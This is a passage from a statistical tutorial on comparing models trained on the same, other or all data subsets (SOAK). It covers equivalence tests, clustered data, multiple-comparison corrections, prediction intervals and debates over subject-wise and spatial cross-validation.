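The margin should depend on how the predictions will be used. For the Mississippi rivers, it could be the extra error that a conservation agency would accept to avoid labelling another riverbed by hand. Only the upper limit matters in that case, because the agency wouldn't mind if the Other model had lower error, so the analyst needs only $t_2$.

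An equivalence test needs a lot of data when the margin is small. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 5% of test rows. Even if the measured difference is zero, showing equivalence within 1 percentage point takes about 1,350 independent test rows. A standard error that is too small also leads to false claims of equivalence, so the corrected one is safer. With ten folds and a measured difference of zero, the corrected standard error allows a claim of equivalence only if the standard deviation of the fold differences is less than about 1.2 times the margin.

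Two models that have learned nothing can also pass an equivalence test, so the featureless baseline is still necessary.

### Rows that come in groups

All of these methods understate uncertainty if they treat rows from the same group as independent. The official test set of the vowel data has 462 recordings from only seven speakers, about 66 each. If the loss differences within each speaker had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard formula for clustered rows would give an effective sample size of $462/(1 + 65 \times 0.1) \approx 62$. An interval that treated the 462 loss differences as independent would then need to be 2.7 times as wide.

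With random folds, the t-test does not detect this problem. Each fold contains a few recordings from every speaker, so if the Other model does poorly on one speaker's vowels, all ten differences rise. The differences then look consistent, and the p-value is tiny. This is good evidence of a gap for these seven speakers, but much weaker evidence of one for other people who speak the same way on average.

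Keeping groups whole lets the spread across folds reflect the differences between groups. With seven speakers, this allows at most seven folds, which leaves six degrees of freedom. For an interval based on individual losses, the analyst can add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(h_i - \bar h)\Big)^2.$$

If every group has one row, this reduces to the earlier formula. If the rows in a group tend to have similar loss differences, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. The estimate is unreliable when there are only a few groups, or when one group is much larger than the rest, like the Arizona polygon with 1,478 pixels. A more precise comparison would need more polygons, because labelling more pixels in the same ones would do little to help.

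## Reporting the minimum and maximum over subsets

A t-test across folds tests one difference on one test subset. SOAK produces two differences for every test subset, each with its own p-value. The twenty data sets that Hocking and colleagues analysed have 49 test subsets in total, giving 98 differences and 98 p-values. To fit each comparison into one plot, they show the minimum and maximum difference over the subsets of each data set, the minimum and maximum p-value, and a dot for the mean.

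### Sorting by the signs of the extremes

Hocking and colleagues then sort the data sets by the signs of the lowest and highest difference:

| Comparison | Minimum and maximum | Subsets count as | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All–Same | Both zero or negative | Similar | Pooling never does harm |
| All–Same | Both zero or positive | Different | Pooling never helps |
| Other–Same | Minimum negative, maximum positive | Similar | Accurate prediction on at least one new subset |
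| Other–Same | Both positive | Different | Inaccurate prediction on every new subset |

Each rule puts ten data sets in each category, and both rules put all twenty in the same categories. Hocking and colleagues had used the same rules in their 2024 preprint and got the same split.

The categories don't cover All–Same differences with opposite signs or Other–Same differences that are all negative. Neither outcome occurred in the twenty data sets, but both nearly did. In the autism survey, the higher All–Same difference was −0.00001 percentage points. A difference this small means that the two models made the same number of mistakes on the 2020 data, and the average was negative only because the fold sizes were slightly unequal. In a benchmark of 4,601 e-mails, the Other–Same differences were −1.43 and +0.06 points, and the positive one amounts to one or two e-mails.

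Neither category covers Other–Same differences that are all negative. This is a weakness because such differences can occur when transfer clearly succeeds. For example, if twenty equal-sized subsets follow the same pattern, each Other model trains on 19 times as many rows as the Same model and will probably have lower error on every subset.

### Four vineyards

Suppose a model detects mildew in photographs of vine leaves from four vineyards. These are invented results from ten folds, with differences in percentage points:

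| Vineyard | Photos | Same | Other | All | Other–Same | All–Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 10.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% | −0.6 (p = 0.077) | −0.9 (p = 0.006) |
| B | 3,000 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 10.4% | +0.2 (p = 0.63) | −0.6 (p = 0.077) |
| C | 2,500 | 12.0% | 11.7% | 11.3% | −0.3 (p = 0.47) | −0.7 (p = 0.034) |
| D | 500 | 9.0% | 23.0% | 12.5% | +14.0 (p < 0.001) | +3.5 (p = 0.021) |

The SOAK summary reduces this to two lines:

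| Comparison | Minimum | Maximum | Smallest p | Largest p | Subsets count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other–Same | −0.6 | +14.0 | < 0.001 | 0.63 | Similar |
| All–Same | −0.9 | +3.5 | 0.006 | 0.077 | No category |

The maximum shows that training on the other vineyards more than doubles the error on vineyard D. This has little effect on the average because vineyard D supplies only 5% of the 10,000 photos. Averaged over all the photos, the Other model is only 0.4 points worse than the Same model, and the All model is 0.5 points better. Someone who saw only these averages would expect transfer to work and would pool the data.

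The label "similar" also hides the failure, because one negative difference is enough for the label to apply. A grower at D needs a local model, while the growers at A, B and C can use the pooled one.

The summary also separates each difference from its p-value, and the largest difference may not have the smallest p-value. For the forest fires, the largest All–Same difference is from fire 306 (p = 0.008), while the smallest p-value is from fire 395 (p = 0.000006).

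A pooled score can hide large differences between subsets. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* describes a model for dialysis patients at four centres, tested by leaving out one centre at a time. The AUROC was 0.601 for all patients together, but 0.628, 0.789, 0.462 and 0.773 for the separate centres. The model was useful at two centres and no better than guessing at the third. The third centre had only 70 patients, so its AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.07 and the true value could be somewhat above 0.5. The study included no Same models, so this centre may simply be hard to predict.

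### Worst-group error

Researchers who want a model to work for everyone often report its error on the part of the data where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) define this worst-group risk in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* as the highest expected loss over a set of named groups, which would be subsets in SOAK. One of their networks distinguished waterbirds from landbirds with 97.3% accuracy on average, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. Another, which predicted hair colour in photographs of celebrities, had 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

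For Other models, the worst-group error and the maximum that SOAK reports are

$$\max_\sigma R_{\text{Other}}(\sigma) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\sigma \big[R_{\text{Other}}(\sigma) - R_{\text{Same}}(\sigma)\big].$$

In the example, vineyard D has both the worst-group error and the largest difference, but the two can occur in different subsets because a subset can have a high error just by being hard to predict. This happened with the All models when Hocking and colleagues pooled the two collections of upright digits. The linear model's error was higher on MNIST (11.8%) than on EMNIST (11.3%), but pooling had raised the error more on EMNIST. The worst-group error is the better guide to whether a model is safe to use everywhere, while the largest difference shows where a local model would help most.

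Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the highest group loss instead of the average. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs was 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. The method needs training rows from every group, so it could improve an All model's predictions for a neglected subset but not for a subset left out of training.

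### When the signs mislead

Suppose two subsets of equal size come from the same distribution. Each Other–Same difference is then equally likely to be positive or negative. If the two differences were independent, both would be positive a quarter of the time, and the subsets would count as different despite having the same distribution. Both would be negative another quarter of the time, and the data set would have no category.

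In practice the two differences aren't independent, because the Other model for A is also the Same model for B. If that model is better through luck in training, it tends to have lower error on both subsets, so the differences tend to have opposite signs. With a correlation of −0.5 between the differences, the chance that both are positive falls from 1/4 to 1/6, which is still far too high for a rule meant to detect real differences.

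Unequal subset sizes alone can give the two Other–Same differences opposite signs, as in CIFAR10, where the model trained on more images had the lower test error on both subsets. Unequal sizes can also hide a real difference between subsets. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the two differences have opposite signs when the true means are 0.1 apart, so the subsets count as similar.

With only two subsets, the average of the two differences is more informative than their signs, because the effect of size cancels out when the subsets are alike. All ten data sets in the "similar" category have two subsets, and Hocking's blog post *soak volcano* gives average Other–Same differences between −0.7 and +0.4 points for them. In the "different" category, the averages range from 2.1 to 81.1 points. The split into ten similar and ten different data sets therefore looks sound, although the rule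 behind it could easily fail on other data.

### Ranges widen with the number of subsets

The more subsets there are, the further apart the luckiest and unluckiest results will be. The next table assumes that no subset has a real difference, that every measured difference has a standard error of 1 point, and that the results are independent and normally distributed:

| Subsets | Average distance from minimum to maximum | Chance that all differences are positive | Chance that the smallest p-value is below 0.05 |
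|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 25% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 6% | 18.5% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | About 1 in a million | 64% |

A range of 4 points would be surprising with two subsets and ordinary with twenty. The number of subsets also affects how the Other–Same rule sorts data sets, because a single negative difference prevents a data set from counting as different.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in measures of how unevenly a model performs across demographic groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups. The gap between the highest and lowest group scores overstated the true gap, and the excess grew with the number of groups, partly because each group became smaller. Other common summaries also overstated the differences between groups.

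Their remedy is to use the variance across groups and subtract the part due to sampling noise. For differences $\hat d_\sigma$ with standard errors $\text{SE}_\sigma$ and mean $\bar d$, this gives

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{\sigma}(\hat d_\sigma - \bar d)^2 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{\sigma}\text{SE}_\sigma^2,$$

or zero if the result is negative. The Other–Same differences for vineyards A, B and C have a standard deviation of 0.40 points. With standard errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the corrected value is only 0.16, so most of the variation among these three could be noise. Adding vineyard D, with a standard error of 2.0, raises the corrected value to 7.0.

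This measure doesn't automatically grow with the number of subsets, so it is better than the range for comparing a data set of 2 subsets with one of 20, although an estimate from 2 subsets is very rough. The formula treats the estimates as independent, which is only approximately true for SOAK. Lum and colleagues also warn against using ordinary resampling to compute an interval for this measure, because resampling adds noise. When they simulated equal performance in every group, they never got a 95% interval that contained the true value of zero until they also corrected for this added noise.

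### What the smallest and largest p-values support

The smallest of several p-values is not a valid p-value, even if each t-test is valid. With four independent tests and no real differences, at least one p-value falls below 0.05 with probability $1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%$. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of subsets. If the result is below 0.05, it is good evidence that at least one subset has a real difference. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) notes that this correction is usually very conservative, so it can miss real differences.

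To find out which subsets differ, the analyst can use Holm's method. For the All–Same differences of the four vineyards, it works like this:

1. Sort the p-values: 0.006 (A), 0.021 (D), 0.034 (C) and 0.077 (B).
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/4 = 0.0125$. It is lower, so pooling makes a real difference at A.
3. Compare the next with $0.05/3 = 0.0167$. It is higher, so stop.

Three of the four p-values were below 0.05, but only the gain at A remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 3.5-point increase in error at D may well be real, and would matter to the grower if it is, but this test doesn't establish it.

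According to the R manual page for *p.adjust*, there seems to be no reason to use the plain Bonferroni correction, because Holm's method is at least as powerful and makes no extra assumptions. Both methods work for any kind of dependence between tests, which SOAK needs because its models for different test subsets share training rows.

Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values into one, often has more power but assumes the tests are independent. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) simulated 100 tests with no real effects, two-thirds of them correlated. Fisher's method wrongly found at least one effect in 23.4% of runs, compared with 4.6% for Bonferroni.

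The largest p-value needs no correction. If one subset has no real difference, its p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, so the largest p-value can't fall below 0.05 more often than that. A largest p-value below 0.05 therefore supports the claim that every subset has a real difference. The drawback is low power. If each of four independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, all four detect one only 41% of the time.

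Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, treats these two claims as the ends of a scale that runs from "at least one" to "all". Dror and colleagues use the steps in between to count the data sets on which one algorithm beats another. With $p_{(u)}$ for the $u$-th smallest p-value, the options for SOAK are:

| Claim | Condition at the 5% level |
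|---|---|
| At least one subset differs | $S \times p_{(1)}$ is at most 0.05 |
| These particular subsets differ | Holm's method selects them |
| At least $u$ subsets differ | $(S-u+1) \times p_{(u)}$ is at most 0.05, and so is the corresponding value for every smaller $u$ |
| Every subset differs | The largest p-value is at most 0.05 |

The signs still need checking, because SOAK's p-values are two-sided. For QMNIST, both Other–Same differences are significant but in opposite directions.

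These tests strongly support the failures of transfer in Hocking's published results. In all ten data sets in the "different" category, every Other–Same difference is positive and the largest p-value is at most 0.022. Nadeau and Bengio's correction raises the largest p-value for the four-region tree data to about 0.09 but leaves those for the other nine data sets below 0.05.

The evidence about pooling is more mixed, even with the ordinary t-test. Pooling did significant harm on every subset in only five of the ten "different" data sets (the three image pairs, the rivers and the four-region trees). It helped significantly on every subset in only three of the ten "similar" ones (FashionMNIST, STL10 and the e-mails). In five more, it helped significantly on at least one subset after a Bonferroni correction. The corrected p-values for waveform and the autism survey are 0.08 and 0.32, so these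 two are classified as "similar" based only on the signs.

### What to print beside the range

A reader can check all of this only if the report gives each subset's difference, number of rows and interval. For the vineyards, that takes four lines:

| Vineyard | Photos | Other–Same (95% interval) | All–Same (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0.1) | −0.9 (−1.5 to −0.3) |
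| B | 3,000 | +0.2 (−0.7 to 1.1) | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0.1) |
| C | 2,500 | −0.3 (−1.2 to 0.6) | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.1) |
| D | 500 | +14.0 (9.5 to 18.5) | +3.5 (0.7 to 6.3) |

The number of rows matters because small subsets often produce the extremes. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports that predicted risks matched actual outcomes well at every hospital except the two with the fewest patients. At D, the interval for Other–Same is wide but far from zero, so the small number of photos can't explain the failure.

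With more subsets, a forest plot is easier to read than a table. It shows each subset's estimate and interval on its own line, with the overall estimate at the bottom. *Developing and validating the CE-MACE model*, a study of heart attacks and similar events after flare-ups of chronic lung disease, uses a forest plot to show its results by region. In *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) give a checklist for medical studies that covers variation in performance between centres and results for individual centres. They warn that ignoring such variation can make performance estimates highly misleading.

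Hocking acknowledges in the blog post that the ranges "hide the details" of each subset, and redraws the All–Same plot with one labelled dot per subset. The new plot shows each subset's difference and p-value, but no confidence intervals. Widening each subset's interval to a confidence level of $1 - 0.05/S$, where $S$ is the number of subsets, gives 95% confidence that all the intervals are right at once. For four subsets, that level is 98.75%.

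## What the observed subsets say about a new one

Other–Same differences describe the subsets that were in the comparison. Someone choosing a model for the next river or survey year wants to know about a subset that wasn't. The argument from one to the other goes like this:

1. Each Other model predicted a subset that it had not seen in training.
2. On every observed subset, its error was close to that of a model trained locally.
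3. The next subset will differ from the observed ones about as much as they differ from one another.
4. A model trained on all the observed subsets will therefore do about as well on the next one as a local model would.

SOAK guarantees step 1 and measures step 2. Step 3 is an assumption about where the subsets came from, and no way of splitting the same data can test it. The conclusion also needs a reasonable number of subsets, because two good results are weak evidence about how much results vary.

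### Is the next subset like the others?

Step 3 would be safe if the observed subsets and the new one were all drawn at random from all the places where people might use the model. Few data sets are collected this way. Hospitals volunteer for studies, and survey years arrive in order. The four forest fires that Hocking and colleagues analysed all burned in 2020 or 2021, so leaving out one fire at a time can't measure how well a model would work after ten years of changes in forests and satellites.

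Subsets can also be closely related. The sonar surveys covered four rivers in two watersheds, and three of the rivers (the Bouie, the Leaf and the Chickasawhay) are in the same watershed. When one of these three is the test subset, the Other model has trained on the other two. Leaving out all three together would be a fairer test of how well a model would predict a river in a third watershed, but only the Pearl would remain for training. In the malicious-prompt study, which had a similar problem, accuracy was much lower when Fomin left out two related sources together.

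### A prediction interval for the next difference

If step 3 holds, the spread of the observed differences shows how far the next one might be from their average. With $S$ subsets, mean difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$ across subsets, a 95% prediction interval for the next subset's Other–Same difference is

$$\bar d \pm t_{S-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{S}}.$$

Here $t_{S-1}$ is the two-sided 95% critical value of the t distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new subset's own variation and the $1/S$ for uncertainty about the mean.

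Suppose four subsets have differences of 1, 3, 5 and 11 points. The mean is 5, the standard deviation is 4.32 and the critical value is 3.18, so the interval is

$$5 \pm 3.18 \times 4.32 \times \sqrt{1.25} = 5 \pm 15.4,$$

or about −10 to 20 points. The Other model did worse on all four subsets, but on the next one it could plausibly do better than a local model or much worse than on any subset so far. A confidence interval for the mean is narrower, at −2 to 12 points, but it answers a question about the average subset.

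A second method drops the assumption that the differences are normally distributed. If the new subset is drawn in the same way as the observed ones, its difference is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $S+1$ differences. It therefore falls between the smallest and largest observed differences with probability $(S-1)/(S+1)$.

| Subsets | Critical value $t_{S-1}$ | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations | Chance that the next difference falls within the observed range |
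|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 33% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 60% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 82% |
| 20 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 90% |

Hocking and colleagues' data sets have two to four subsets each, so the difference for a new subset would fall between the minimum and maximum they report only 33% to 60% of the time. Reaching 95% would take 39 subsets.

With two subsets, the prediction interval is the mean plus or minus 11 times the gap between the two differences. In the autism survey, the Other–Same differences for the two years were close, at −0.06 and +0.20 points, but the interval for a third year is still about −2.8 to 2.9 points. The local models' error is about 2.5%, so the interval covers everything from perfect prediction to about twice that error.

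These intervals are approximate for several reasons:

- **The differences share training data.** With four subsets, any two Other models have two of their three training subsets in common, and each subset's rows also train its own Same model. The formula treats the differences as independent, and there is no simple correction.
- **Errors have limits.** For the forest fires, the All–Same differences of 6.3, 0.0, 6.0 and 0.5 points give an interval of −9 to 15. The Same models' errors were all below 5%, so pooling could hardly lower the error on a similar fire by 9 points. Only the upper end is informative.
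- **The final model has more training data.** It learns from all $S$ subsets, whereas each Other model learned from $S-1$. This usually makes the observed differences slightly pessimistic.
- **A few similar subsets can hide a rare kind.** In the earlier example, the differences at vineyards A, B and C give an interval of −2.2 to 1.8 points, but the difference at vineyard D was 14.

### More rows or folds do not replace more subsets

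Suppose the true differences vary across subsets with standard deviation $\tau$, and the loss difference on a single row has variance $v$. With $n$ test rows in each of $S$ subsets, and treating the subsets as independent, the average difference has a squared standard error of

$$\frac{1}{S}\Big(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{n}\Big).$$

Extra rows shrink only the second term. If $\tau$ is 4 points and the standard deviation for a single row is 19 points, about the same as in the earlier example with 1,000 test rows, the results are:

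| Data | Total rows | Standard error of the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 subsets of 1,000 rows | 4,000 | 2.02 points |
| 4 subsets of 10,000 rows | 40,000 | 2.00 points |
| 8 subsets of 500 rows | 4,000 | 1.45 points |

Using ten times as many rows from the same subsets barely helps, while spreading the original 4,000 rows over twice as many subsets helps a lot.

Extra folds and repeated cross-validation add even less because they create no new patients, as Baygin and colleagues point out. They also warn that leaving out one medical centre at a time gives a very uncertain estimate when there are few centres.

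### Adding a 2021 survey year

Hocking and colleagues caution that SOAK results are limited to the observed subsets and may not represent subsets collected later. In the autism survey, for example, combining 2019 and 2020 helped slightly, which suggests that adding 2021 may help too, but it may not if the pattern in 2021 is very different. They recommend running SOAK again on all three years once the 2021 data are available.

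This is good advice for the survey, because each new row already includes its label, the diagnosis. It is less helpful for rivers and fires, where the purpose of transfer is to avoid labelling the new subset. A small labelled sample from the new river would at least let users check the Other model before relying on its map.

Years also have an order, which SOAK does not take into account. When 2019 is the test subset, the Other model is trained on later years, which is impossible in real forecasting. With three years of data, the closest match to the intended use is to train on 2019 and 2020 and test on 2021, but this gives only one example of predicting a future year.

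### New patients or new records

Researchers disagree about whether leaving out whole subsets is the right test. In medicine, the dispute is about data with many records per person. Record-wise cross-validation splits the records at random, so a person's records can be in both the training and test data. Subject-wise cross-validation keeps all of a person's records on the same side of the split. If each person is a subset, record-wise splitting tests an All model and subject-wise splitting tests an Other model.

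Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue for subject-wise splitting in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. They imagine diagnosing Parkinson's disease from the walking speeds of two healthy people (1.0 and 0.4 metres per second) and two patients (0.6 and 0.2). They estimate that the accuracy for a new person would be roughly 50%. But with ten records from each person, record-wise cross-validation gives 100%, because a speed of 0.4 identifies the slow healthy person.

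They found the same kind of gap in phone sensor data from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. Record-wise error was about 2%, however many people and folds they used. Subject-wise error was 27% with two people and two folds, 9% with 30 people and two folds, and about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. In a simulation where they could measure the true error on new people, the subject-wise estimate was much closer to it than the record-wise estimate.

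Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 (45%) split their data by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the same direction as in the experiment.

Two reviewers of that paper and its authors set out their disagreements in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*. Max Little made the main objections:

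- **The training and test data differ.** If each person's records cluster around different values, leaving out a person gives a test set with a different distribution from the training set. Cross-validation theory assumes that the two are the same.
- **Records from one person may be independent.** In speech recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, the correlation between successive recordings of the same person averaged only 0.06.
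- **The model may underfit.** Removing a person can remove part of the pattern that the model needs.
- **The estimate is unstable.** People differ a lot, and many studies include only a few.
- **Other confounds remain.** If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease, and subject-wise splitting won't reveal this.

The first three objections depend on where the next record comes from. If it comes from one of the same people, Little's model is right and record-wise splitting is suitable. If it comes from a new person, the same mismatch between training and test data will occur in the clinic, and part of the pattern will be missing there too. The low correlation doesn't change this, because two recordings from one person can be uncorrelated once we account for that person's average and still be more alike than recordings from two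 different people.

Saeb and colleagues reply that their method requires the study to recruit people at random from the target population. This is step 3 with people as the subsets. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, says that for clinical purposes, the intended use should determine how the data are split. Testing a diagnostic tool for new patients requires leaving out all the records of some people, while testing a tool that tracks a known patient requires leaving out that patient's later records. He shares Little's concern about instability and recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data rather than testing on one person at a time.

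What the gap means depends on what a Same model can learn from a single subset. In the activity data, each person did all six activities, so a phone could train a model on its owner's labelled records, and the 2% error is a reasonable target for a personalised system. The 100% accuracy in the Parkinson's example is not a reasonable target, because each person has only one diagnosis, just as each drone recording had only one drone.

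Researchers still use both kinds of split. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a systematic review from September 2026, describes two studies that split pooled observations at random, one that left out whole participants, and one that didn't report which split it used. In a tutorial from October 2026, Baygin and colleagues side with Saeb and Varoquaux, arguing that the unit left out must match what will be new when people use the model.

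### New regions or the same map

Ecologists have a similar dispute about how to test maps. They measure something, such as forest biomass, at some points, then train a model on satellite and climate data to predict it across the whole map. Nearby points tend to be alike, so a random split gives most test points a close neighbour in the training data. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) argued for separating test points from training points by distance. Their model explained between 14% and 53% of the variance in forest biomass in central Africa, depending on the validation method.

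Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as its average performance over all its cells, including cells close to a training point. Spatial cross-validation tests only predictions far from the training data, so it measures accuracy only on the hardest part of the map. It also removes from training whole environments that the final model will have seen.

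They tested this on a region of the Amazon measuring 928 by 1,642 kilometres, treating an existing biomass map as the truth. This allowed them to calculate the real error of each new map:

1. Choose 500 cells as training data, either on a regular grid, at random or in clusters.
2. Train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on 28 environmental inputs and predict the whole region.
3. Estimate the map's error by random cross-validation, by two spatial methods with a separation distance of 350 kilometres, and from a fresh random sample of 500 cells.
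4. Compare each estimate with the real error, and repeat everything 500 times.

| Training points | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation | Fresh random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| Random | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| Clustered | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |

Wadoux and colleagues conclude that a probability sample of the mapped area is the only sound way to assess a map. Their experiment supports this for a map of the region the training points came from. It didn't include a map of a different region, which is what matters for transfer.

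Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) added that case in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* by repeating the Amazon experiment with moderately clustered training points and with a map of a new region. For each task, they measured the distance from every map cell to its nearest training point. In random splits, the distances from test points to their nearest training points were close to these only when the training points were spread randomly over the map. In spatial splits, the distances were far too long, except when the map covered a new region.

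They say that researchers still don't agree on what to do when there is no probability sample, and that most real maps fall between the two extremes. They propose choosing folds so that the distances from test points to training points match those from map cells to training points. Linnenbrink helped to develop the method they use for this, but the principle is consistent with the evidence from both sides. All four researchers who wrote the 2021 critique also worked on *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). Linnenbrink and colleagues list that paper among the simulation studies in which spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic unless the sample points were strongly clustered.

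Much of the dispute is therefore about where people will use the predictions. Someone filling in a map between existing measurements needs something like the All model's error, while someone predicting in an unmeasured region needs the Other model's error. Linnenbrink and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between inputs and output may be different in the new region, and matching distances can't detect such a difference.

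### Predicting recovery across schizophrenia trials

A study of schizophrenia treatment shows how hard it can be to explain a failure on new subsets. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs as subsets. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. Each of the 1,513 patients had 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. The main task was to predict whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks.

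The model was an elastic net, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Its score was balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients who remitted and its accuracy on those who did not. A model that ignores the predictors scores 0.50.

| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the training patients | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
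| Cross-validation within a trial (Same) | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth (Other) | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The largest drop, from 0.72 to 0.60, occurs within each trial, so it shows that the models had fitted noise in their training data and does not measure transfer. The drop from Same to Other is 0.06, more than half of the Same models' advantage over chance. It occurred even though the Other models were trained on 1,032 to 1,414 patients and the largest single trial had only 481.

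Chekroud and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the failure. The patients may differ too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the right information, or outcomes may depend on details of how each trial was run. The researchers found little evidence of transfer even between the most similar trials. They saw the same pattern when they used a random forest or other definitions of recovery.

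Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*. They argue that 217 predictors were too many for so few patients, because useless predictors can hide weak but real ones. To keep differences between trials from affecting their test, they mixed patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials and drew training sets of the same sizes as in the original study. They first used only 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received drug or placebo. Then they added columns of random noise to match the original number of predictors.

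| Model | 33 predictors | With noise added |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The noise alone lowered accuracy to about the level that Chekroud and colleagues had found on unseen trials. Poor accuracy on a new trial therefore doesn't prove that trials differ.

Hieronymus and colleagues then combined five algorithms, using the 33 predictors. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 with 384 training patients to 0.63 with 4,384. On three further trials, which had no placebo group, it reached 0.68. They also left out each of the 18 trials in turn and compared the result with the range expected from random splits of the same size. Two of the 18 results fell outside the 95% range. If trials made no difference, about one would fall outside by chance, and two or more would do so about a quarter of the time.

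This is better evidence about new trials than five subsets can give, but all the trials tested risperidone or the closely related drug paliperidone, so it doesn't show transfer to other drugs. The three extra trials had fewer dropouts and slightly more remissions, and may have been easier to predict. Hieronymus and colleagues say that the accuracy is still far too low for clinical use. The accuracy may also partly reflect that patients who start close to the threshold for remission are more likely to cross it.

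Their explanation doesn't fully account for the original gap either. Having too many predictors should hurt the Same models most, since they had the fewest patients, yet they scored higher. Part of their advantage may come from tuning. Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 settings and reported the within-trial score on the same folds they had used to choose the best one, which tends to inflate the score. Repeating the comparison with tuning inside each training set would show how much of the 0.06 gap remains.

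Hieronymus and colleagues have also softened their claim. In their 2024 preprint, *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*, they wrote that the poor results "more likely" reflected the number of predictors. In the 2025 version, they say the number of predictors is enough to explain the results but accept that differences between trials may have contributed.

Other recent results are more encouraging. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) trained models on two groups of patients with psychosis, one with established schizophrenia and one in a first episode. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission after three months was 62.4% to 69% within the groups and 63.5% to 65.7% when a model trained on one group predicted the other. *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*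 (2025) also reports successful prediction across two trials, and lists having only two trials as a limitation. Even if a third trial were drawn at random from the same population as the first two, it would have a one-in-three chance of a worse result than either.

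## The cost of the runs

More subsets give better evidence about a new subset, but each one adds $3K$ model fits. SOAK fits a Same, an Other and an All model for every combination of the $S$ test subsets and $K$ folds, for a total of $3SK$ train/test splits. Hocking and colleagues point out that this number is linear in $S$, which makes SOAK feasible on data with many subsets.

The twenty data sets have 49 test subsets, so the linear-model study with ten folds had 49 × 3 × 10 = 1,470 splits. Each split required eleven fits, ten in a ten-fold search for the penalty and one on the whole training set, for a total of 16,170. The splits ran in parallel on a computing cluster, each limited to one processor, 64 GB of memory and two days.

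Tuning can take far more computation than this. The grid for boosted trees had five learning rates and five numbers of trees. Trying every pair takes 25 × 10 + 1 = 251 fits per split, or almost 370,000 for the same 1,470 splits. The L1-regularised linear model takes less computation to tune because one inner fit covers a range of penalties.

### Fits that repeat

Many of the $3SK$ fits are duplicates. Each row keeps the same fold number whichever subset is being tested, so the All training set for fold 1 is the same for every test subset, and one model could predict the fold 1 rows of all of them. With only two subsets, A and B, the Other model for A is also the Same model for B.

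| Subsets | Splits | Distinct fits | With ten folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S = 2$ | $6K$ | $3K$ | 30 instead of 60 |
| $S > 2$ | $3SK$ | $2SK + K$ | 90 instead of 120 for $S = 4$ |

Fifteen of the twenty data sets have two subsets, one has three, and four have four. By this count, 880 of the 1,470 splits have distinct training sets, and the other 590 reuse one of those training sets.

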